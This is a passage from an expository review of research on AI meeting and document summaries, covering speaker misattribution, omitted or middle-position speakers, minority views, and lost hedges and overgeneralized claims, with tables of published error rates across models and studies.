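The best recent evidence on meetings comes from Khairy and colleagues at Microsoft, although they tested answers to questions rather than summaries. They gave each model a labelled QMSum transcript and asked questions a participant might ask a meeting assistant. The 20 transcripts covered six product-design meetings with four speakers each, six research meetings with four to eight, and eight parliamentary sessions with seven to 105.

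To find mistakes efficiently, the researchers used one program to plan which kinds of question to try next, based on the model's earlier mistakes, and another to write the questions from the transcript. An LLM judge then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness. A score of 3 or lower on either counted as a failure. The researchers asked each model up to 200 questions per transcript, and a language model later sorted the failures into eight kinds.

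| | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 177 | 349 | 523 |
| Failures as a share of answers | 5.2% | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Speaker misattributions | 19 | 47 | 102 |
| Misattributions as a share of failures | 10.7% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| Misattributions as a share of answers (approximate) | 0.6% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Fabricated action items | 28 | 29 | 52 |

The last two rows and the numbers of misattributions are derived from the percentages that Khairy and colleagues published. Stronger models credited the wrong speaker much less often, but they improved less on fabricated action items, where the model turns a general discussion into a task with an owner or a due date that nobody agreed to. GPT-5.2-chat did this about as often as GPT-4.1, and more often than it confused speakers. Both errors create much the same problem for the person who receives the task, because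 they never made the commitment.

The search for difficult questions inflated the failure rates. In a comparison on five transcripts, it found failures in 7.1% of answers, against 2.9% when the program chose the kinds of question at random. An ordinary user would presumably see fewer mistakes. But each failure received only one label, so an answer that both named the wrong person and overstated a decision might not count as misattribution. Many questions also don't require a name in the answer. The judge seems to have missed few swaps, since it caught 93 of the 95 that the researchers planted in correct answers.

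The models failed least often on questions about parliamentary sessions, which have many speakers but long, formal turns. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 3.4% of these questions, compared with 5.8% for research meetings and 7.0% for product-design meetings, and the other two models showed the same order. However, failures on parliamentary material were more often severe. These rates cover every kind of failure, so they don't establish that wrong names followed the same pattern, but they suggest that a panel with an orderly moderator may be easier than a four-person brainstorm.

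Formality doesn't always help, though. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) tested summaries by GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 on 114 city-council meetings, private meetings and White House press briefings. The press briefings were especially hard to summarize accurately. They resemble a panel's question session, in which a few people answer many questioners, but this result is about accuracy in general, not about whether summaries credit the right speaker.

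Correct speaker labels make a large difference. In the artificial meetings by Porada and colleagues, the systems started from audio and assigned about a third of the tasks to the wrong person, even with name lists and voice samples, though they got only about 10% to 14% of the words wrong. A readable transcript can still be a poor basis for a summarizer to decide who promised what.

### Patients, relatives and clinicians

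A patient, a relative, a nurse and an interpreter may all speak during a clinical visit, and the note has to attribute each symptom to the right person. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, ten of the clinicians interviewed described drafts that attributed content to the wrong speaker or included discussion that did not concern the patient. Some errors changed the medical history. One draft gave a patient their spouse's transplant status. Another included a conversation about a chemotherapy order, which began when a nurse came in to discuss a different patient.

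These errors can come from the speaker labels or from the summarizer. If the software mistakes the spouse's voice for the patient's, the summarizer receives a faulty transcript. If the patient says "my husband had a transplant" and the note lists a transplant under the patient's history, the label was right and the summarizer made the mistake. Both errors produce the same sentence in the note, so a clinician who corrects it may not know which step failed. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* adds that such errors can be hard to notice, because the note may read naturally even when its meaning has changed.

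The interviews show that misattribution happens in practice and can matter, but they are weak evidence of what share of notes is affected, because the ten clinicians are people who reported a problem. A clinician who uses a scribe for hundreds of visits might remember one striking mistake.

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* measures a related problem. An interpreter speaks for someone else, so a correct speaker label does not identify whose words are being interpreted. In simulated visits, the researchers checked whether 20 interpreter errors ended up in the notes of two commercial scribes. One scribe carried over 11 and the other 12, and about half of these were omissions. In 11 of the 20 errors, the interpreter had changed or added something. Each scribe carried over five of those, recording things the original speaker had not said.

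The problem mainly affected patients. One scribe carried over eight of the ten errors in the interpretation of patients' speech, and the other carried over all ten. For clinicians' speech, they carried over three and two of the ten, respectively. The scribes may have relied on the clinicians' original words where they could, whereas patients' accounts reached the note through the interpreter. The test covered 20 errors in staged visits and doesn't measure how often scribes confuse speakers, but it shows that a summarizer can pass on one person's mistake as another person's statement. A panel with simultaneous interpretation would carry the same risk.

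### The rates side by side

| Study | Material | Speakers | Model | Unit of counting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirstein and colleagues, *What's under the hood* | 35 QMSum meetings | About 4 to 34 on average, by type of meeting | GPT-3.5, Zephyr | Summaries with a wrong or missing reference to a participant | 9% each |
| Same study | Same meetings | Same | LED, DialogLED | Same | 11% each |
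| Same study | Same meetings | Same | Pegasus-X | Same | 40% |
| Kirstein and colleagues, *What's Wrong?* | 200 summaries of QMSum meetings | About 4 to 34 on average, by type of meeting | Five older models, pooled | Summaries with any coreference error | 19% |
| Ramnath and colleagues | 192 chats with an AI assistant | 2 | Llama-3.3-70B | Summaries with swapped speakers | At most 24% |
| Khairy and colleagues | 20 QMSum meetings | 4 to 105 | GPT-4.1-mini | Answers whose main fault was a wrong speaker | About 3.0% |
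| Same study | Same meetings | Same | GPT-4.1 | Same | About 1.4% |
| Same study | Same meetings | Same | GPT-5.2-chat | Same | About 0.6% |

An average of these rates would be meaningless. The first four rows include missing names, and the *DIAL-SUMMER* figure is an upper bound that includes turns in the wrong order. The Microsoft researchers looked for hard questions, while the others summarized whatever was in the conversation. The models also span several years of progress. None of the rates comes from a panel, a podcast or a clinical note.

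The unit matters most. A summary counts as faulty if any of its sentences credits the wrong person, so longer summaries fail more often even when the model is equally careful with each sentence. Suppose a model has a 0.6% chance of naming the wrong speaker in any one sentence, and that the errors are independent. In a panel summary with 20 attributed statements, the chance of at least one wrong name is

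1 − (1 − 0.006)²⁰ ≈ 11%.

At an error rate of 3% per sentence, the chance that a panel summary misattributes something is about 46%. The 0.6% and 3% rates come from answers to questions, and nobody has shown that they hold for sentences in panel summaries. But a model that gets more than 99% of sentences right could still misattribute something in one panel summary out of nine.

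## Which speakers are left out?

A summary can credit every statement to the right person and still misrepresent a meeting by leaving people out. Suppose the invented panel had a fifth member, an auditor, who argued that the safety test measures the wrong thing. A summary that reported the other four accurately and omitted the auditor would contain no false sentences, but its readers would think nobody on the panel had questioned what the test measures.

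Cunningham and colleagues, following earlier work on news, distinguish two ways summaries can treat groups of speakers unfairly. Summaries show inclusion bias when they systematically omit some groups, and hallucination bias when they invent or misattribute more statements for some groups than for others. The researchers measure inclusion bias by recall (how much of a speech reaches the summary) and hallucination bias by precision (how much of what the summary attributes to a speaker is supported by the speech). The auditor's recall would be 0, but their scoring would give her a perfect precision of 1 because the summary attributes nothing to her.

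### Speaking order in the European Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether language models systematically omit speakers, using 50 plenary debates from 2005 and 2006 with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. They chose old debates because they needed both the original-language text and an official English translation, which the Parliament later stopped producing. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, and two small open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. Each model summarized both versions of every debate using four methods, for a total of 2,000 summaries across the five models.

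For every speech, another model extracted what the summary attributed to that speaker, and the researchers scored the extract's similarity to the speech from 0 to 1. They then fitted a curve to the scores:

logit(*μ*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x* + *β*₂*x*²

Here *μ* is the expected score and *x* is the point at which the person spoke, from 0 at the start of the debate to 1 at the end. The logit, ln(*μ* / (1 − *μ*)), keeps predictions between 0 and 1. A negative *β*₁ means scores fall after the opening speeches, and a positive *β*₂ bends the curve back up towards the end.

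When the models summarized a whole debate in one step, the curve for Sonnet 4 (*β*₁ = −4.41, *β*₂ = 3.31) implies a score of about 0.46 for someone who spoke at the start, 0.17 in the middle and 0.22 at the end. Haiku 4.5 also favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last ones and left out many in the middle. Speaking position had a much weaker effect for GPT-5, whose scores fell from about 0.50 at the start to 0.42 in the middle and 0.40 at the end, with no significant upturn.

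Some of this could be justified if the most important speeches tend to come first. The regression did not include speakers' roles, so it can't rule that out. But the Claude models favoured the start of the same debates in which the small models favoured the end, so the position of the important speeches can't justify both patterns.

These debates averaged about 25 speeches, mostly by people who spoke once or twice. On a panel, the same four or five people speak throughout, so a model that covers the middle poorly would omit some of each person's remarks. The person most at risk of being left out is probably someone who speaks only in the middle, such as an audience member with a question.

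### Summarizing each speech first

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to give equal attention to all speakers. One of the four methods did this, with no significant effect on the order bias of any model. With GPT-5 it lowered the scores throughout the debate, from about 0.42 to 0.28 for a speaker in the middle. Perhaps GPT-5 mentioned more people and said less about each, but the published results don't show why the scores fell.

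What worked better was hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes small pieces of the source before it combines them. The fullest version had three steps:

1. The model reads one speech at a time and fills in a template: a one-line headline, the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments, any proposals, and two or three quotations.
2. It merges the results by theme, writing one summary of all the positions and others of all the issues, all the arguments and all the proposals.
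3. It writes the debate summary from those four thematic summaries.

In the first step, the model processes one speech at a time, so no speech can be overlooked because it falls in the middle of the debate. The later steps work with short, comparable entries. A debate of 25 speeches takes 30 runs of the model instead of one.

Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier paper, *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023), found that hierarchical summarization helped with scientific papers but did harm in every other domain. They think the difference depends on how the text is divided. Scientific papers have a prescribed structure, and the researchers borrowed one for debates from research on legislative bargaining.

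The table shows the scores that their published coefficients imply.

| Model | One step: start | Middle | End | By theme: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
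| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Merging by theme flattened the curve for all five models, partly because early speakers did worse with both Claude models and GPT-5. With Haiku 4.5, early speakers lost more than those in the middle gained. The choice of model mattered more than the method, since a speaker in the middle did better with GPT-5 in one step than with any other model merging by theme.

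The thematic step seems essential. A shorter version that went straight from the individual speeches to the final summary made the small models' bias worse. For Phi-4, it raised the implied score at the end of the debate from 0.19 to 0.55 and left the middle at 0.08.

### Language and party

The remedy did not remove differences by language. Cunningham and colleagues grouped languages by their number of Wikipedia articles, a rough guide to how much of each language the models had seen in training. Speakers of less common languages scored lower, though the effect was always smaller than that of speaking order. The penalty for not speaking English was clear with the Claude models, but the researchers could detect none with Phi-4 and Gemma 3 for speeches in the middle of a debate, because those scores were already so low.

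They had expected the penalty to disappear when the models worked from the official English translations, but it didn't. They suggest that the translations may have lost information, since the Parliament often translated through a third language. The measurement may also be at fault, because the score compares an English extract with a speech in its original language, and the scoring software is weaker in less common languages. The penalty is therefore less certain than the order effect.

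Party differences also remained. The Claude models represented left-of-centre groups better than other groups. Phi-4 did too, but this showed only with the hierarchical methods, since its one-step summaries had already left out too many people from every party because of speaking order. The advantage was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries included more of what left-of-centre members said. A reader who checked each sentence against the transcript would not notice this inclusion bias.

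### Do models still neglect the middle?

Position bias is the tendency to use some parts of a text more than others because of where they appear. According to *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, it was stronger in two Llama 2 models before they were trained as chatbots than after, which suggests that models acquire it during their initial training on large amounts of text.

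Position bias has since shrunk, at least in question answering. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which answered the question, and varied that document's position. GPT-5.2's results at the best and worst positions differed by only 2.1 percentage points in English, compared with 6.8 for a very small Qwen model. Earlier research had found drops of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. Results varied even less for models that reason at length before answering. But these findings may not hold for summaries, where the model has to decide what matters without a question to guide it.

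For summaries, Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, argue that researchers had exaggerated the problem by tracing content through shared word pairs, which misses paraphrases. They used a program that compares meanings and found that five small or older models drew more evenly on news articles and chats than human summarizers did. When they joined two texts and swapped their order, the number of sentences that a model used from the first text changed by at most 0.84, which they call modest. In one case, though, the number was 2.58 instead of 3.41, about a quarter less for the people in that chat.

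Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025) come closest to studying meetings in *PoSum-Bench*. They had ten small open models summarize 2,773 conversations in English and French, and found a strong preference for the beginning or end of short dialogues but almost none in long meetings. They warn against taking this as evidence of balance, because a summary that covers little of a long meeting may have too little content to show a preference. Scores on their scale also shrink as conversations get longer. Control summaries that they copied entirely from one end of a conversation scored about 1.5 for short dialogues and under 0.2 for long meetings.

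These findings are compatible with the parliamentary ones because Rahimi and Sun trace content, while Cunningham traces content that the summary attributes to a particular person. If the tenth speaker in a debate repeats an argument and the summary credits it only to the second speaker, the summary includes the argument but leaves out the tenth speaker.

### Minority views

Summaries can also leave people out because few others agree with them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with written answers from 2,000 people in the United States, half of them asked about tariffs and half about how AI had changed their lives. Each person also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Eighteen models summarized the answers, and a smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person.

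People who thought they were in the minority scored lower with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find answers with unusual content, such as one that welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race. Across ten topics with 300 answers each, these answers scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, compared with a difference of 0.001 for randomly chosen groups. The two minority groups overlapped by less than 10%.

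People who merely felt they were in the minority often wrote things like "I'm not sure", and the paper suggests that less confident answers are easier to overlook. If the same happens in meetings, a summary might leave out a cautious speaker's whole point, not just the hedge.

The gaps are consistent but small, and the scoring model's results correlated only moderately with people's judgments (about 0.5). The model might also score unusual opinions lower regardless of the summary's content, and a comparison with random groups can't rule that out. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) appears to cite this research as evidence that the order of opinions also matters, but the paper's own test of two models found no such pattern among up to 1,000 comments.

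Summaries can also present a disagreement as a consensus. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) studied this with film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. For about 40% of the films, critics flatly disagreed on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. Some strong models, including GPT-5, handled the conflict reasonably well while writing the summary, but others did much worse. Results were more consistent when a program first recorded each critic's verdict on each aspect and calculated the overall verdict that disagreed least with all of them. The language model then only had to put that verdict into words.

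Like the parliamentary remedy, this method settles what the summary will contain before the writing starts. But it suits a film's rating better than a panel's record. If the program simply adds up the disagreements and picks the verdict with the smallest total, it will choose the majority's view on each aspect. Even a fair verdict of "mixed" would not tell readers that the auditor objected.

Human-written texts, which are often the alternative to an AI summary, leave out minority views as well. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulated the lawmakers of six Swiss parties and had them deliberate on 12 proposals that went to a popular vote. The AI-written statements that resulted, of at most 200 tokens, generally covered more of the range of views within a party than the party's own press release did. But the views were those of simulated lawmakers, and a press release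 is an easy standard to beat because it is supposed to present a united front.

### An objection that nobody takes up

Suppose the auditor raises her objection in one sentence, the moderator thanks her, and the panel spends the next 20 minutes on the format of incident reports. The format comes up dozens of times in the transcript and the objection once. Aghaebe and colleagues note that many summarizers implicitly use frequency as a sign of importance. Such a summarizer would favour the format over the objection.

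*ThreadSumm* (2026), a system for summarizing online discussion threads, tries to counter this. To test it, its developers sorted each thread's sentences into five groups by meaning and counted how many groups the summary covered. A view that appeared once could therefore count as much as one that everybody repeated. ThreadSumm mostly covered more groups than other methods. With only five groups, though, a lone objection might end up in the same group as the remarks it objected to.

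None of these experiments measures how often a summary drops an objection raised once in a live meeting. Film critics and survey respondents write separately, so they have no chance to ignore each other. In a meeting, silence after an objection might mean that the others agreed, disagreed or were short of time. The sentence "the panel agreed on the format" is accurate about the format, but readers may assume that the panel agreed on more.

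### Should a summary weight its speakers?

The argument for weighting speakers by importance is that readers want the main points, and people in a meeting don't contribute equally. The regulator's decision creates a duty for every developer, while the moderator may only be introducing the next speaker. Giving both equal space would waste the reader's time. In a large consultation it would also be impossible. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes one on consumer protection in the European Union that drew 4,325 responses, and no readable summary could mention them all.

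The case for representing every speaker is that the summarizer may misjudge who is important. The models in the parliamentary study in effect treated speakers as more important if they spoke at certain points in the debate or belonged to a left-of-centre party. An objection that seems minor may also turn out to be the important one. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that models should represent minority views faithfully even when aggregating towards a majority position, and counts equal voice among the values of deliberation.

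A system can do well by one standard and badly by the other. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in news summaries, scores equal fairness and ratio fairness separately, with lower scores meaning less bias. Google's Gemma 3 12B was less biased than the smaller Gemma 3 4B on equal fairness (0.481 against 0.586) but more biased on ratio fairness (0.540 against 0.409). Anyone who calls a summary balanced therefore has to say which kind they mean.

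A panel summary can reconcile the two sides by including every speaker and using importance only to decide how much space each one gets. In the invented panel, the moderator took up only ten of the summary's fifty words, and the auditor's objection would fit into about ten. For a consultation with thousands of responses, the nearest equivalent is to include each distinct position, even the rare ones, and say roughly how many people held it.

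## Do summaries keep the hedges?

Language models often lose hedges when they rewrite or summarize a text, and most of the models researchers have tested raise a claim's stated certainty more often than they lower it. Estimates of how often the certainty changes range from about 2% to 75%, largely because researchers count different things. None of the studies below used a panel or a meeting; the closest used transcripts of Japanese medical videos. Most of the others used scientific papers and hospital notes, whose writers usually choose their hedges more carefully than people do when they talk.

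### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion as the share of rewrites in which *δ*, the change in expressed certainty, is not zero. It has an upward part (*δ* > 0) and a downward part (*δ* < 0). If a model rewrites 100 sentences and makes 30 more certain and 20 less certain, its certainty distortion is 50%, of which 30 percentage points are upward and 20 downward.

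Older programs for measuring certainty score each text separately. In controlled tests, they scored most texts so high that their scores barely changed when a rewrite became more certain. The researchers therefore had an LLM judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, compare the certainty of each source and its rewrite. They labeled the texts "Text A" and "Text B" without identifying the original, and the judge chose one of five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If both answers favored the same text but differed in strength, the researchers used the milder one, and if the answers favored different texts, they counted the pair as a tie.

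The researchers then compared the judge with people on 240 pairs. Because people agreed so little with one another, the researchers used the average answer as the standard. The judge's correlation with that average was 0.47, and a typical person's correlation with the average of the others was 0.34. The judge is therefore a better guide to how sure a text sounds than a randomly chosen reader, but still a rough one.

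### Results by model and task

Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The researchers had selected half of the X-ray sentences for their uncertainty. The models also rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, and the X-ray sentences for patients without medical training. The table shows the certainty distortion for each task. The last two columns show how many rewrites were more certain than the original for each one that was less certain.

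| Model | Science, paraphrase (%) | Science, news (%) | X-rays, paraphrase (%) | X-rays, for patients (%) | Up per down, science | Up per down, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
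| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Belem and colleagues report that most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. That was true of three of the five models on scientific findings, while the other two raised and lowered it about equally often. Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

Rewriting text as news changed certainty the most, partly because models adopted the style of science journalism. One source sentence said that some studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini wrote that researchers or scientists "have discovered" this, while gpt-5.4-nano kept the original phrase. A model that writes up a panel as a news story might also present a researcher's early results as discoveries.

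Heavily hedged sentences have more room to become surer than less sure, which alone could produce a tilt toward certainty. To check this, the researchers compared equal numbers of the least and most certain scientific findings. All models except gpt-5.4-nano made 50% to 75% of the least certain findings surer, but made only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones less sure. Shortening doesn't fully explain the tilt either. Shorter rewrites tended to sound surer, but even among news rewrites within one word of the original length, several models made 45% to 55% surer.

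Most of the changes were small, however. Distortion in news rewriting falls from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6% when the count includes only pairs in which one text is "clearly" surer, though four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The 75% figure therefore includes any detectable change, and far fewer rewrites would seriously mislead a reader.

Larger models were not reliably better. In news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, but the largest GPT-5.4 model had about the same rate as the smallest (46.1% and 44.3%). On X-ray sentences, size made no consistent difference.

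The researchers also tested whole documents. The five models paraphrased 500 scientific abstracts and summarized their main findings, and the judge compared each claim that appeared in both the abstract and the model's version. The models changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of these claims, and they raised it 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. When they paraphrased or simplified full X-ray findings, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences. These tests are closer to real summarization than the single-sentence ones, but the researchers have not yet checked this version of the judge against human judgments.

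### Rewriting a rewrite

A panel summary may go through several rewrites, for example from meeting notes to a newsletter to a social media post. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original sentence.

Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but X-ray sentences kept changing in later rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly changed for any model. In one series of rewrites, effusions (fluid around the lungs) went from ones that "could" be there to ones that "may be present" and then "are present". No single step looks like a serious mistake, so an editor who compared each version only with the previous one might accept them all.

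The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per word as the scientific findings, so later rewrites would have had more hedges to remove. The researchers offer this only as a possible reason. Kwon found in *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) that hedges also disappear when AI systems compress conversations into memory notes.

### Dropped findings and overstated findings

A model can also lose a hedge by leaving out the whole statement. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, scored that separately. They used rules to extract 9,184 pairs from 1,200 hospital documents, each consisting of a medical finding and the words that showed how sure the author was. The pairs fall into five levels:

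- clearly absent ("no evidence of")
- probably present ("likely")
- possibly present ("may")
- undetermined ("unclear")
- only under investigation ("rule out")

For each document, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote a handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient.

One of the five measures is the share of findings that appear in the output. The other four cover only those findings, and are the shares that kept the same level of certainty, lost their hedge entirely, became more certain but stayed hedged, or became less certain.

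With a plain request, the models kept the right level of certainty for 34% to 46% of the findings they mentioned and stated 38% to 45% as definite. When the researchers told the models to rely only on the source and keep uncertain statements uncertain, the share at the right level rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, reaching 62.5% at best.

The next table combines the published rates for Claude Haiku 4.5's handoff summaries to show what happened to every 100 findings in the source.

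| Outcome | Plain request | Guarded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the summary | 45 | 32 |
| Same level of certainty | 24 | 42 |
| Stated as definite | 23 | 17 |
| Moved to another level | 4 | 4 |
| In none of these categories | 4 | 5 |

A single score for "hedges preserved" would have been 24 out of 100 for the plain request, which would hide that most of the other findings were missing, not overstated. A summarizer could also avoid overstatement by leaving out every uncertain finding, but then the next doctor wouldn't know that anyone suspected pneumonia. Omission and overstatement can do different kinds of harm, as the missing speaker and the dropped hedge did in the invented panel's summary.

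The benchmark has some weaknesses. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked a sample of the pairs and found 82% of them correct. About a third of the pairs are clear denials such as "no pneumonia", so the scores don't measure hedges alone. Automatic scoring may also miss a hedge when a model replaces medical wording with everyday language, which would make the versions for patients look worse than they are.

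Still, the models don't seem to lose hedges mainly because they fail to recognize them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain each of 500 findings was, it gave the right level for 78.4%. In handoff summaries written from a plain request, it kept the right level for only 45.6% of the findings it mentioned.

### Conversational and formal hedges

People often hedge in speech with "kind of" or "I wonder", where a report would have "it is possible that". Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, counted conversational and formal hedges separately in the transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about medicine. Their conversational list includes *tabun* (maybe), *nanka* (kind of) and *kamo* (might), and their formal list includes *osoraku* (probably) and *kanōsei* (possibility).

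Summaries by Qwen2, a small older model, cut conversational hedges from more than 4 per 100 words to about 0.9. Formal hedges rose slightly, to about 0.5 per 100 words, but this offset little of the loss. A speaker's "maybe, kind of" might become "there is a possibility", but more often it would disappear.

Words that express certainty also became less frequent, so the summaries did not necessarily sound surer. They seem to have removed much of the speakers' personal manner, including both emphasis and hesitation. When the researchers instead had a model pick out medical sentences and keep their original wording, hedge rates didn't change significantly.

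The changes may matter to a program that reads the summary. The researchers asked another language model which videos contained harmful false information. It missed one of the 64 such videos when it had the full transcripts and 32 when it had the summaries. The summaries had also lost emotional language and gained institutional and technical terms, so the missing hedges may explain little of the difference.

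This study comes closest to a panel because its material is speech, but a YouTube presenter controls the talk more than a panelist who has to answer unexpected questions. The study also counts words from a list without checking how each one was used in its sentence.

### Claims that become too broad

A summary can keep a hedge and still claim too much. Suppose the researcher on the invented panel says, "Our early results suggest the test misses about a third of failures," and the summary reads, "Early results suggest that safety tests miss about a third of failures." The summary keeps "suggest" but turns a claim about one test into a claim about safety tests in general.

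Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured this kind of error in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The sources were 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three changes:

- A statement about particular patients or a stated number of them becomes one about a whole category.
- A past result becomes a present-tense rule. For example, coffee that "did not" cause more irregular heartbeats in a trial becomes coffee that "does not" cause them.
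- A description becomes a recommendation.

Summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to contain at least one such broad claim. Those from the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Newer models generally did worse than older ones. The broad claims often included words such as "may" or "suggests", so a measure of hedging alone would have missed many of them.

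In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts the measurements but disputes that they show exaggeration. He argues that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper and that readers expect a summary to interpret findings. The study counts any broader wording as an error, even where the rest of the paper might justify it. The objection is fair when judging whether a summary misleads people about the science, but weaker for a panel, where a summary is supposed to record what each speaker claimed. If the researcher spoke about one test, a summary that attributes a broader claim to them is wrong, even if that claim might be reasonable.

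There seems to be no formal replication of the study. Grawitch tried its three prompts on the paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably get the same errors. He calls this an anecdotal check, and a test on one article can't show whether newer models have improved.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests that at least one newer model still favoured broad wording. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people and two models how best to report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the people, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified sentence 52% of the time, though DeepSeek's answers were closer to the human ones. The models only picked a sentence, so the test doesn't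 show how often they would write an unqualified one in a summary.

### Why did asking for accuracy backfire?

Peters and Chin-Yee also tested whether instructions helped. They asked only for a summary in one prompt, told the model to work step by step in another, and warned it in a third, "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The table shows the percentage of 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, that contained at least one broad claim.

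| Text | Simple prompt | Step by step | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The accuracy prompt made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as people who try not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test that explanation. One outside expert in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* thought a deeper analysis of the prompts might have clarified the results.

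Instructions helped in the 2026 studies. Belem and colleagues added three, one at a time, telling the models to keep the meaning, to add nothing unsupported and to keep the original certainty. Together, these lowered certainty distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. The instruction about certainty also removed most of the bias toward greater certainty, which the other two had left in place. About 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty, but roughly as many lowered it as raised it.

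The wording of the prompts may partly explain the difference. The helpful prompts specified what to preserve, whereas "do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't mention hedges or scope. A model could follow that instruction by getting the drug names and numbers right and still turn "reduced" into "reduces". This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2026 instruction to add nothing unsupported was almost as general and did not backfire.

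The studies also used different models and measured different things. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as too broad if it contained even one broad claim. If the accuracy prompt led to longer summaries, each summary had more chances to include such a claim, which would have raised the count. Belem and colleagues compared single sentences, where length matters less. Nobody has run both kinds of prompt on the same models and scored the results with both measures, so the cause is still unknown. For a panel summary, asking for hedges explicitly seems safer than asking for accuracy.

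The studies also disagree about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and recommended the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making texts sound more certain. The difference might again come from the models or the measures. A low temperature is not enough to protect hedges. Du and colleagues used 0 throughout, and their models still turned about two in five of the findings they mentioned into definite statements when given the plain request.

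### How often do people exaggerate?

Human writers lose hedges too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research on press releases, news and social media that suggests people inflate around 30% of scientific findings when passing them on. The team also applied its own judge to human-written news about the findings in its test. Certainty had changed in 23.9% of those texts, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites.

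The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because a reporter can read the whole paper and interview its authors, while each model had one sentence and an instruction to imitate a newspaper. But the gap suggests that the models were doing more than reproducing science journalists' average habits.

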